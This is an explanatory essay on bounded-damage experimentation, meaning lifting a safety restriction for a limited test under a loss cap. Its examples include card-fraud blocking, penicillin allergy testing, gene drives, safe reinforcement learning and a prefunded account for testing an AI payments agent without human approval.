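# Bounded-damage experimentation: lifting a safety restriction for a limited test while capping the worst-case loss

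## What it means to lift a restriction within a loss limit

In a bounded-damage experiment, people suspend a safety restriction for a small set of cases and a short time to find out whether it is necessary. They first choose a maximum loss and ensure that even the worst outcome will not exceed it. A restriction is any rule, barrier or required approval meant to prevent harm, such as a block on suspicious card payments, a note in a medical file that rules out penicillin, or a requirement that a person sign off what an AI system proposes to do. Doctors, payment companies and regulators all run similar tests, though few use this name and many guarantee less about the worst outcome than the definition requires.

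### Why the evidence is missing

An effective restriction and an unnecessary one can both leave a record with few accidents, so the record alone can't show whether the restriction is needed. The payments company Stripe warns in the guide to its fraud system, Radar, that a merchant who wants to start allowing payments that Radar used to block has "no way of knowing" which of them would have been fraudulent.

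*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's conference talk about Stripe's fraud detection, describes a team that trains a model on past payments and blocks every payment the model scores above 50. A year later, the team trains a new model with the same method and the same kinds of data, and it performs much worse. The old model had been blocking the payments that the new model needed to learn from. Adaptation by fraudsters does not account for so large a drop.

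Courts have the same problem with bail. Defendants whom judges keep in jail can't miss a court date, so the data for predicting missed court dates leaves out many of the people judges thought risky. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this problem "selective labels" and notes that estimating what a detained person would have done if free requires assumptions beyond the data. Anxious patients face a similar problem. Someone who avoids coffee shops for fear of mockery never finds out that the other customers would have taken no notice. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) describes the usual remedy, a "behavioral experiment" in which the patient rates the belief from 0 to 100 percent, does the feared thing, and compares the prediction with what happened.

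The missing evidence also biases restrictions towards being too tight, because people tighten a loose restriction after somebody gets hurt, but no visible harm prompts them to loosen a tight one. Many penicillin allergy labels, for example, are wrong but stay in place. In the United States, 10 to 15 percent of people report a penicillin allergy and fewer than 1 percent have one, according to Dore, Otto and colleagues (2025) in *Clearance of penicillin allergies via direct oral provocation testing (DOPT)*. In Britain, about one patient in ten carries the label and nine labels in ten are wrong, as Begum, Dhlandhlara and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Life Application of the Penicillin Allergy Decision Rule (PEN-FAST) Score*. Most of the labels date from childhood, and some record only diarrhoea or vomiting. Doctors who see the label prescribe something else, so the patient never gets the chance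 to show that they tolerate penicillin. The label is associated with a 50 percent higher risk of infection after surgery and a 14 percent higher risk of death from any cause. Sicker patients may account for part of these associations, but they suggest that a restriction can do harm even when none is recorded against it.

Lifting the restriction everywhere would produce the evidence quickly, but it would leave the size of the loss uncontrolled, because harm accumulates until somebody notices it. A cardholder may take two months to dispute a fraudulent charge. If Stripe stopped blocking suspected fraud, its merchants could bear two months of losses before anyone had a full count.

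### The four parts of the design

The people who run a bounded-damage experiment decide four things. They choose a restriction to relax, which means lifting it temporarily and in part. They set the scope of the relaxation, meaning the people, places, actions, amounts and systems it applies to; the old rule still covers everything else. They set its duration. Before the test starts, they also set a tolerance, which is the largest loss they agree to accept from the test.

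The supervised penicillin test has an explicit restriction, scope and duration, but its tolerance is implicit. A clinician picks an adult whose allergy history scores as low risk, gives a single 250 mg dose of amoxicillin, a common penicillin, and watches for 60 minutes. Dore and colleagues pooled 15 studies in which 1,786 patients completed the test. Sixty-six of them (3.7 percent) had some reaction, usually a rash, and none had anaphylaxis, a severe reaction that can kill. Clinicians who run the test accept a rash and a very small chance of something much worse.

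In the simplest scheme that Manapat described, Stripe lets through a random 5 percent of the payments its model would have blocked. In Manapat's invented figures, 100,000 payments score above 50 and would be blocked. Of the 5,000 let through, 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent, and blocking them all would have turned away about 20,000 honest payments without anyone being able to count them. Manapat also imagines a risk team that tolerates $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses to evaluate the model. Setting the release rate at 5 percent would not by itself keep losses within that limit, since 4,000 fraudulent payments of even $50 each would cost $200,000. Someone would also have to track the losses and stop releasing payments when the limit was reached.

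Regulatory sandboxes resemble bounded-damage experiments. In a sandbox, regulators temporarily ease some legal requirements so that a firm can test a product. In its conclusions of November 2020, the Council of the EU described sandboxes as frameworks for testing innovations for a limited time and in a limited part of a sector, with supervision and appropriate safeguards. This definition includes limits on scope and duration but no numerical limit on losses.

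Simulation is safer than any of these, and anyone who can learn enough from it should use it first, but a simulation contains only what its builders put in it. Stripe supplies test card numbers that always produce a charge with a given risk level. A merchant can use them to check whether a rule fires, but not to learn how thieves will respond to it. Stripe also searches past payments for those that a new rule would have matched. This helps with a rule that blocks payments, but not with one that allows them, because the payments it would newly allow were blocked at the time and have no outcomes to examine.

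Keeping the restriction avoids the risk of a test but leaves any hidden drawbacks of the restriction in place. Lifting it outright yields the most data, but the size of the resulting loss is unknown. A bounded-damage experiment gives up most of that data to limit the loss, and how useful the limit is depends on its type.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A loss limit of "no more than $20,000" can mean several things, and under some of those meanings the owner of a test can go bankrupt without breaking the limit. Here, L is the total loss from the test and B is the limit.

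- **Hard cap:** L is at most B in every possible outcome, because nothing more is within reach.
- **Probabilistic bound:** L is at most B except with a small stated probability, such as 1 percent.
- **Bound on the average loss:** the average of L over all the ways the test could go, each weighted by its probability, is at most B.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same ranking. Its lowest level, where a system encourages safety without guaranteeing it, includes limits on expected total cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) still lists such limits among the most common formulations in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. One reason is that an average cost has the same mathematical form as an average reward, so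 much the same algorithms can handle both.

Suppose a firm has $300,000 in reserve and sets B at $20,000. The test it is considering has a 99% chance of costing nothing and a 1% chance of costing $1 million.

| Guarantee | Condition | Does the test meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Loss never exceeds $20,000 | No |
| Probabilistic bound | Loss exceeds $20,000 with a probability of at most 1% | Yes, just |
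| Bound on the average loss | Average loss is at most $20,000 | Yes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |

The average loss is only half of the limit, but the test has a 1 percent chance of leaving the firm owing $1 million, more than three times what it has. A larger company that ran 50 such tests would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of taking that loss at least once. The probabilistic bound also permits this test, and it is weaker in one way because it would still hold if the rare loss were $100 million, whereas the average would rise to $1 million, far over the limit.

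*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example to show the difference between a hard limit on damage and a limit on average damage. At each step, a program can go left, which earns one point and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. With a hard limit of 5 units, the best plan is to go left five times and then right, so every run does exactly 5 units of damage. With an average limit of 5, the paper's solution is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. Damage then averages 5 units, but that probability implies that one run in six does no damage, a third of runs exceed 5 units, and about one in 38 reaches 20 or more.

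To stay within the hard budget, the program must also track how much damage it has already done. Castellano and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the present situation is not enough. In their example, such a rule can comply only by moving right immediately and earning nothing. They therefore have the program also take into account a running total of the remaining budget.

A very low limit on the average number of unsafe steps per run also keeps the chance of any unsafe step low, because that chance is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. If the expected number is at most 0.01, for example, the chance is at most 1 percent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies humanoid and aerial robots, uses a cost function based on this fact. The conversion is conservative, because some policies would meet the 1 percent bound but not the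 stricter limit on the average. Meeting that limit is also hard to verify in advance. In a run of 200 steps, 0.01 unsafe steps means one in 20,000, and someone must have grounds for believing that figure before the test begins, though the restriction has often prevented anyone from gathering the evidence.

Capping the loss requires some prior knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the unknown system behaves. The penicillin test has better evidence behind its assumptions than most. None of 1,786 patients had a severe reaction, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate at roughly 1 in 600. That figure covers only patients like those in the studies, and Dore and colleagues warn against extending their findings to people at high risk of a true allergy.

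Only the hard cap holds regardless of outcome. It depends on a fact about what is within reach, such as the balance of an account, rather than on an estimate of how often things go wrong. The distinction can blur in practice. For example, the budget in Castellano and colleagues holds with probability one when the moves that can do damage are known in advance, but only with high probability when the program has to learn them from samples.

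### Bounded exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, introduced the idea to AI safety as "bounded exploration". The paper considers programs that learn by trial and error, which must sometimes take actions that do not look best in order to find out what they do. A bad action may only lose points in a video game, but it may crash a robot helicopter. Engineers often guard against this by programming an escape, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. This works as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers have thought of them all.

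Bounded exploration requires less foresight. If designers know that even the worst action in some region is recoverable or can do only limited harm, they can let the program act freely there. The paper's example is a quadcopter far above the ground, where a person or another control program has time to rescue it whatever it tries. The altitude offers little protection without that rescue. A test with a hard cap relies on limited harm instead of recovery, because the loss cannot exceed the cap even if the program always takes the worst available action and nobody intervenes.

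The 2016 paper described bounded exploration in a single paragraph, as one of six approaches. Ten years later, Vignola and colleagues still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge. Their algorithm, one of many later ones, guarantees with high probability that the average cost of each run stays under a threshold, which is much weaker than a cap on the worst-case loss.

### An AI agent that pays suppliers

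A firm might make 10,000 supplier payments a month. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, prepares each payment, and a person approves it before the money leaves. The approvals take up staff time, and the firm cannot tell from its records how much money they save, because it never learns whether a supplier would have returned the money if a refused payment had gone out, or whether the agent would prepare payments as well if no one were checking.

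To find out, the firm opens a separate account, puts $100,000 into it, and drops the approval step for payments from that account alone. The agent may make up to 20 payments a day of at most $500 each, and the test runs for 10 working days. The agent can therefore make at most 200 payments, or 2 percent of a month's volume, and spend at most $100,000.

The test lifts the requirement for human approval on payments of up to $500 from one prefunded account for 10 working days. The firm's loss tolerance has to be at least $100,000, because it could lose that much.

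The payment limits and the account balance each independently cap the loss at $100,000. If the agent gets around the $500 limit and empties the account on the first morning, the firm still loses at most $100,000, provided that the bank allows no overdraft and nobody adds money to the account. The balance serves as the running budget that a hard cap needs, because it falls with every payment and payments stop when it reaches zero.

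The $100,000 cap allows for all 200 payments going wrong, so it may look far too large next to the average loss. If one payment in 1,000 independently goes wrong and loses the full $500, the average loss over 200 payments is $100. But a single agent prepares all the payments, so one flaw could misdirect every one of them. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the average loss is still $100, but a failure would lose $100,000. The firm cannot tell beforehand which risk it faces, and does not need to, because the hard cap limits the loss in both cases. The cap covers only money paid out, so it would not limit the harm if the agent sent a supplier's bank details to the wrong person.

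## Judging whether the worst case can be capped

In the supplier-payment test, the money at risk has a firm ceiling but the harm from leaked bank details has none. Before the people responsible for a test choose a tolerance, they therefore need to list the ways it could hurt someone and put four questions to each:

1. Can the harm spread by itself?
2. Can it be undone?
3. Is there a fallback, meaning a known safe state or policy to return to?
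4. Does the harm grow smoothly from a known safe point, or can it jump?

Spread comes first because limits on scope and duration do little against a harm that can leave the test and carry on without it.

### Can the harm spread by itself?

In 1995 scientists were testing a virus on Wardang Island, 3 km off South Australia, as a way to control the country's rabbits. They kept the animals in quarantine pens, and the authorities had a plan, Operation Garter, in case the virus reached the mainland (Effler, 2015, *Australia's War against Rabbits*). According to *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, the virus spread between pens on 23 September and probably reached the mainland on 1 October, 11 days before anyone confirmed a case there. By 26 October people had found dead rabbits more than 300 km away, and flies may have carried the virus there. The virus was established nationwide within 12 months, according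 to *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data*.

A gene drive is designed to spread. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so more than half the offspring inherit it. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, show that a rare drive becomes more common if f(1 + P) > 1, where P is the chance that the copying works and f is a carrier's reproductive success relative to a wild animal's. With P = 0.5 and f = 0.9, the product is 1.35, so the drive's frequency grows by about 35 percent a generation while it is rare, even though carriers reproduce less than wild animals.

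In simulations of gene drives, releasing 10 animals into a population of 500 made invasion nearly certain. When the simulations linked five populations of 100, one migrant every two generations was almost always enough for a moderately efficient drive to escape the first. Limiting the number of animals released therefore does not cap exposure. These simulations modeled drives that alter a population, and a drive that wipes out its hosts might disappear before it escapes.

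Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, add that people may carry such organisms across borders on purpose. Somebody smuggled the rabbit virus into New Zealand in 1997, and rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion a year, so a drive that kills rats would tempt many smugglers. They think a self-spreading drive probably cannot be field-tested safely. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* argues that a field trial showing that such a drive works in large wild populations would already have caused the international spread it was meant to assess.

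Sterile male insects, by contrast, are self-limiting. They leave no offspring, so the programme needs repeated releases, as *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* notes, and its effect fades when the releases stop. A "daisy-chain" drive falls between the two. Its designers split it into parts, so that C copies B and B copies A, but nothing copies C. Half of each carrier's offspring do not inherit C, later generations lose B, and the drive stops. This limit is a prediction from models, and Esvelt and Gemmell want rigorous laboratory tests before anyone tries even a local drive outdoors.

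### Can it be undone, and is there a fallback?

An irreversible loss does not rule out a test if the loss is small. For example, a firm can absorb a mistaken $500 payment that a supplier refuses to return. Irreversibility rules out the test when the loss could also exceed any limit the firm would accept, or when someone outside the firm would bear it.

Publishing an AI model's weights, even as a trial, does not cap the worst-case loss. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model, change it and pass on copies. If a developer published weights for two weeks to see whether misuse followed, it could take the files down on day 14 but could not retrieve the copies, so misuse could continue after the test. The risk is easier to bound when the developer offers the same model through its own servers, because it can switch off access. Publishing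 the weights may still be a good idea, but the developer has to justify it as a permanent decision, since a trial period would offer no protection.

A fallback has to be safe in itself and still reachable while something is going wrong. Stopping is a safe fallback for a payments program but a poor one for a car in the fast lane. The firm's fallback is to restore human approval, which works only if the firm keeps its approvers on staff during the test.

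### Can the harm jump?

When harm grows in step with exposure, a small trial gives some warning about a larger one. Australia's earlier attempt to control rabbits with myxoma virus shows how that warning can fail. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, the virus barely spread after the first field releases, which took place in very dry country without the mosquitoes that carry it. Researchers moved later trials to wetter districts, and from December 1950 the virus spread out of the Murray Valley across much of south-eastern Australia in a single summer, which nobody could have predicted from the dry-country results.

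Some harms have a threshold. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* explains that a gene drive spreads on its own once it passes a minimum frequency, which is very low for some designs and high for others. A trial just below the threshold would look reassuring but provide little evidence about the effects of a release just above it.

In the payments test, the loss can rise suddenly, but it cannot exceed the account balance. The table applies all four questions to the examples.

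| Test and harm | Spreads by itself? | Can be undone? | Fallback? | Can jump? | Can be capped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays suppliers: money lost | No | Sometimes | Human approval | Up to $100,000 | Yes |
| Agent pays suppliers: bank details leaked | Yes, people can copy them | No | None for leaked details | Yes | No |
| Publishing model weights | Yes, people can copy them | No | None | Yes | No |
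| Releasing a self-spreading gene drive | Yes | No | None | Yes | No |
| Releasing sterile insects | No | Largely, as the insects die | Stop releasing | Unlikely | Yes |

The firm can still run its test if it handles the bank details separately, for example by letting the agent choose suppliers by reference number without seeing them.

### A model of when not to act

When no account balance or other external limit caps the loss, safety has to come from knowledge of similar cases. Liaw and Plaut (2026) prove in *Learning When Not to Learn* how much safety such knowledge can provide.

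In their model, a program faces T cases, one after another. Each case is a point x in a space of n dimensions, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. For a payment, the dimensions might be the amount and the time since the supplier's last invoice. The program can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. As with a blocked payment, abstaining gives no information about what committing would have earned.

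Liaw and Plaut measure performance by regret, which is how much less the program earned in total than it would have by making the better choice every time. A program learns successfully if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, T, so that the average regret per case shrinks towards zero.

Without further assumptions, no program can cap its worst-case loss. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The program risks missing the high reward if it ignores either action, and risks permanent low reward if it tries either one.

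Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some give the program enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster. Others let it make its mistakes in a simulation, as *Online Learning 2* describes, but this stops being safe if the program can escape. Plaut and colleagues let the program ask a human mentor about unfamiliar situations, and prove that it can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often.

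Liaw and Plaut do without the mentor, since one may not always be available. They rely on the safe option of abstaining and on two further assumptions. The first is that committing gives a positive reward at the origin, so there is one known safe point. The second is that the reward is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it can't jump suddenly between similar cases.

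**Committing on the first case can make expected regret infinite.** The first theorem concerns programs that always commit on the first case, as many standard algorithms do when they try every action once. If the average distance of cases from the origin is infinite, some reward function gives every such program infinite expected regret.

The average distance can be infinite even when every case is at a finite distance. Suppose half of all cases are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many groups. For the proof, Liaw and Plaut assume the reward falls linearly with distance, r = 1 − L × distance. The average loss on the first case is then L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first attempt does not help, and neither does committing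 with only a fixed probability, because a fixed fraction of infinity is still infinite.

There may be no safe first step. In the second theorem, every case lies at distance T from the origin, which is the known safe point. The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, committing always earns 1, and in the other, the reward falls with distance at rate L, so committing at distance T earns 1 − LT. Both worlds give the same reward at the origin, so knowing that reward doesn't help distinguish them.

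If T = 1,000 and L = 1, a program that never commits gives up 1,000 points in the good world, while one that commits even once loses 999 points in the bad world. A program has no evidence about which world it is in until it commits. If a coin toss decides the world, the expected regret is about 500 either way and grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee better.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region, which is a ball around the origin with radius ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of cases. It divides the ball into small cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps a running average of the rewards from each. It then adds one margin to this average for statistical error and another for variation within the cube. The algorithm commits in a cube unless this total falls below zero, after which it never commits there again.

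For 10,000 cases in two dimensions, the radius is about 9.2 and each square is 0.1 wide. With L = 1, the smoothness assumption means the expected loss from any single commitment inside the region is below 9.4. Losses of that size are small enough for the program to learn from its mistakes over 10,000 cases.

Its expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of cases at distance ln T or more),

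where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The proof adds up three costs. Clearly harmful cubes cost something before the program gives up on them, but the more harmful a cube is, the fewer attempts it takes to show it, and the radius limits the loss per attempt. Cubes where the average reward is close to zero may never be ruled out, though each attempt there costs little. Outside the region, every abstention gives up at most 1, and for any fixed distribution the share of cases out there shrinks towards zero as T and the radius grow.

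The bound is useful only for very long runs. With two dimensions and 10,000 cases, the factor (ln T)^(n+1) alone is about 780, which puts the bound far above the 10,000 points at stake unless the hidden constant is tiny. Adding dimensions raises the bound further. The guarantee also limits only average regret, so it is weaker than a hard cap, and it requires the program to know L in advance.

Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail for payments. Two invoices can match except for one digit of the account number, and that digit may determine whether the money goes to the supplier or to a thief. The proof also assumes that cases are drawn independently from one distribution, but fraudsters choose their cases. The prefunded account caps the loss without either assumption. Both impossibility theorems depend on the possibility of unlimited loss, which the account removes, so the firm can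 try unfamiliar payments that a trusted region would exclude.

### The ruin argument and the cost of precaution

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that some tests should never take place, however large the expected benefit, because they risk ruin. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler has nothing left to bet or a species dies out. The reasoning that makes a small risk of ruin look acceptable once will also justify taking it again, so the total risk grows. At one chance in 10,000 per exposure, the probability of ruin is 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and over 99 percent after 50,000.

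They also treat the harm from global ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, outweighs every finite benefit, so cost-benefit analysis no longer works. In such cases, they would require whoever proposes the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary principle only to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system, and leave local harm to ordinary risk management. They point out that a person who falls 10 metres suffers more than ten times the injury of a 1-metre fall, so keeping each impact small can prevent most of the damage. They also praise engineers who introduce small changes and test them extensively in real conditions. Their argument therefore supports bounded experiments wherever the harm stays local.

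It is hard to decide which harms are local. Taleb and colleagues count the harm from small amounts of nuclear power as local, but not the harm from genetically modified crops, because modified plants can cross with wild ones and cannot then be separated from them. The Parrott Lab, a plant-genetics group at the University of Georgia, replies that Taleb and colleagues ignore biological constraints when they describe how a modified crop could lead to global famine. This disagreement is about how genes and crops behave, so it cannot be resolved by the mathematics of ruin.

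Treating the harm as infinite causes a separate difficulty. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection that if tiny probabilities count, a large enough imagined disaster could prohibit almost anything. Keeping a restriction may also carry a tiny chance of ruin, for instance by delaying a defence against a pandemic. If so, both options have an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses can't show which option is better. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) addresses this problem with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it would. Not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A test deserves special caution when somebody can describe how the harm would spread, as biologists can for a gene drive.

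Restrictions can also kill people. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that people used less energy in very cold weather as a result, and that the resulting deaths outnumbered those from the accident. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the government's energy-saving campaigns also raised mortality, mainly because people used less air conditioning on extremely hot days. The news site Context reported the paper's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year between 2011 and 2015.

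These figures show that keeping a restriction can also harm people. That harm is a reason to want a test, but it has no bearing on whether the test's worst case can be capped. The figures don't show that the shutdown was a mistake, because they leave out any further accidents it may have prevented. They also don't rebut Taleb and colleagues, who would judge a modest amount of nuclear power by cost-benefit analysis anyway.

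### How far to trust the calculation

Even a careful argument that a loss cannot exceed some limit may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues separate the estimate that an argument yields from the probability that a sensible reader should hold after allowing for mistakes in it. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the probability that it is sound. The second is the same product for a flawed argument. A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound.

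In their example, P(X|A) is one in a billion. They suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term is then about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

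The correction matters most when the reported risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a mistake in the reasoning would be 10²⁸ times larger than that. A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but only slightly lower, because the estimate is already so close to zero.

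A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also examine a safety analysis for an earlier American accelerator, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in it. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. If accelerators and cosmic rays could destroy planets, only people on planets that happened to survive could cite their survival as evidence of safety. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

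Errors can enter through the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, or the arithmetic. In Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, the error was in the model. The bomb's planners expected about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The exact cause of the miscalculation remains classified, but Ord and colleagues attribute it to lithium-7, a part of the fuel that supplied most of the energy. The designers had left its reactions out of the model, although they were leading physicists who knew that the stakes were high.

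The test's boundary also protected people less than it seemed to. The US Navy had declared a danger area of 57,000 square miles, and a Japanese fishing boat was 14 miles outside it when fallout contaminated all 23 of its crew. One of them died that September of liver disease that the radiation may have made worse. The Navy had drawn the boundary to keep foreign observers away from the test, so it did not show where fallout would be dangerous. On Rongelap, an atoll 110 miles from the explosion, people waited two days for evacuation. The military afterwards declared a danger zone ten times as large.

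The same doubt applies to a hard cap. The claim that the payments test cannot lose more than $100,000 means P(X|A) = 0, where A includes the assumptions that the bank allows no overdraft and that nobody tops up the account. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that one of these is false, and a 1 in 100 chance that the agent would then overspend. The cap would fail once in 10,000 tests. The firm can accept that risk if the overspend might be another $50,000. The same odds would be alarming for an organism that might spread across a continent, so the people running a test need to consider how much damage could follow if the cap fails, as well as how likely it is to fail.

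A second argument helps if it does not depend on the first. Ord and colleagues give the example of a later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. The study gives three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails: that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, and that dangerous stable ones would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

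The firm has two limits, the restrictions on payments and the account balance. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail in 1 in 10,000 tests. If one administrator's password could change both, a thief who stole it could defeat them together, and the chance of both failing could be close to 1 in 100. The firm can reduce that risk by having the bank enforce the balance and letting nobody involved in the test change it, though even a well-designed limit may not be in force.

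## Choosing how much loss to risk

The prefunded account limits the loss from the payments test to $100,000, but a deposit of $25,000 or $500,000 would have capped the loss just as reliably. To choose an amount, the firm needs to know how much the result would be worth and who else could suffer a loss.

### What the result is worth

A firm that would keep the approval step whatever the test found has no reason to run the test, even for free, because information is worth something only if it might change a decision. Health economists have built a method on this point, called value of information analysis, which values information by how much it improves the expected outcome of the decision. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) explains the method for people who decide which medical research to fund.

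Suppose that approving payments costs the firm $300,000 a year in staff time, and that it thinks the agent is sound with probability 0.6. Dropping approval saves $300,000 a year if the agent is sound. If the agent is unsound, dropping approval costs $2 million a year, even after counting the saved staff time. Compared with keeping approval, lifting it now has an expected value of

0.6 × $300,000 − 0.4 × $2,000,000 = −$620,000.

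Without more evidence, then, the firm should keep approval. Now suppose that it runs a test first and lifts approval only if the agent passes. A sound agent always passes, and an unsound one passes by mistake with probability m, perhaps because its fault rarely shows. The expected value, before the cost of the test, becomes

0.6 × $300,000 − 0.4 × m × $2,000,000 = $180,000 − $800,000m.

A perfect test, with m = 0, is worth $180,000. Fenwick and colleagues call this the expected value of perfect information and use it as an upper limit. A study that would cost more than that is not worthwhile, however well it is designed.

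The payments test would pay for itself when m is under 0.10, even if every test used up the whole $100,000. When m is above 0.225, the expected value is negative before any costs, so a pass does not justify lifting approval and the test is pointless. The threshold is 0.225 because lifting approval breaks even when the agent is about 87 percent likely to be sound, and a pass with m = 0.225 raises the firm's confidence from 60 percent to that level.

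Counting the full $100,000 as a loss is too pessimistic, because payments that reach the right supplier settle bills the firm owes anyway. If only unsound agents lose money, and they lose all of it, the expected loss is $40,000 and the test is worth running when m is under 0.175. The firm must still be able to tolerate losing $100,000, so a firm with only $80,000 should not run this test even if m is zero.

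A bigger test usually catches more unsound agents, so the firm has to weigh the extra accuracy against the extra money at risk. Fenwick and colleagues recommend calculating the net value of several designs and choosing the design with the highest. The miss rates in this table are invented, and each row assumes that the test uses up the whole account.

| Money in the account | Miss rate, m | Value of the result | Value after the cost |
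|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.20 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.12 | $84,000 | $34,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.05 | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| $150,000 | 0.03 | $156,000 | $6,000 |

The smallest test is a poor choice because it misses one unsound agent in five. Raising the amount at risk from $100,000 to $150,000 adds only $16,000 to the value of the result.

This analysis depends on the firm's starting guess of 60 percent. A test is worth most when the firm is nearly indifferent between keeping and lifting approval. This happens at about 87 percent confidence, where perfect information would be worth about $261,000. At 99 percent, it would be worth $20,000, because the firm would lift approval anyway. At 10 percent, it would be worth $30,000, because the test would probably confirm that approval should stay. A firm that can't settle on one number should repeat the calculation with several. Fenwick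 and colleagues warn that leaving an uncertain quantity out of the analysis for lack of evidence amounts to treating it as known.

The time horizon matters as much. If the decision will stand for three years, the totals are roughly three times the annual figures. Many published studies use one year or 10 to 20 years, and Fenwick and colleagues find no clear justification for either choice. If a supplier replaces its AI agent every few months, the firm has much less time to benefit from what it learned about the old one.

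The values of separate pieces of information don't simply add up, either. Suppose the agent could have two independent faults, one in reading amounts and one in reading account numbers. Each has a 77.5 percent chance of being absent, so there is a 60 percent chance that the agent has neither. A perfect test for one fault can raise the firm's confidence that the agent has neither to only 77.5 percent, below the 87 percent it needs, so either test alone is worth nothing. Testing for both is worth $180,000, but a manager who judged the two tests separately would reject both.

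### Who should set the limit

So far the firm has borne the whole $2 million loss. Suppose instead that suppliers bear half of it. The firm's own expected value from testing is then $180,000 − $400,000m, so it would act on a pass with a miss rate m of up to 0.45, twice the rate that is acceptable when everyone's losses are counted.

Passing a test with m = 0.375 raises confidence in the agent from 60 to 80 percent. If the firm runs this test and lifts the approval requirement after a pass, it expects to gain $30,000, but the firm and its suppliers together expect to lose $120,000. Without the test, the firm would have kept the requirement out of self-interest, so the weak test leaves the firm and its suppliers worse off overall than no test.

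*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2024, revised November 2025) studies what a regulator should do about a firm like this. In its model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. The firm chooses a level of development or deployment, which could represent the amount of research or the number of users, and cannot later lower it. Higher levels help society if the technology is beneficial and hurt society if the technology is harmful.

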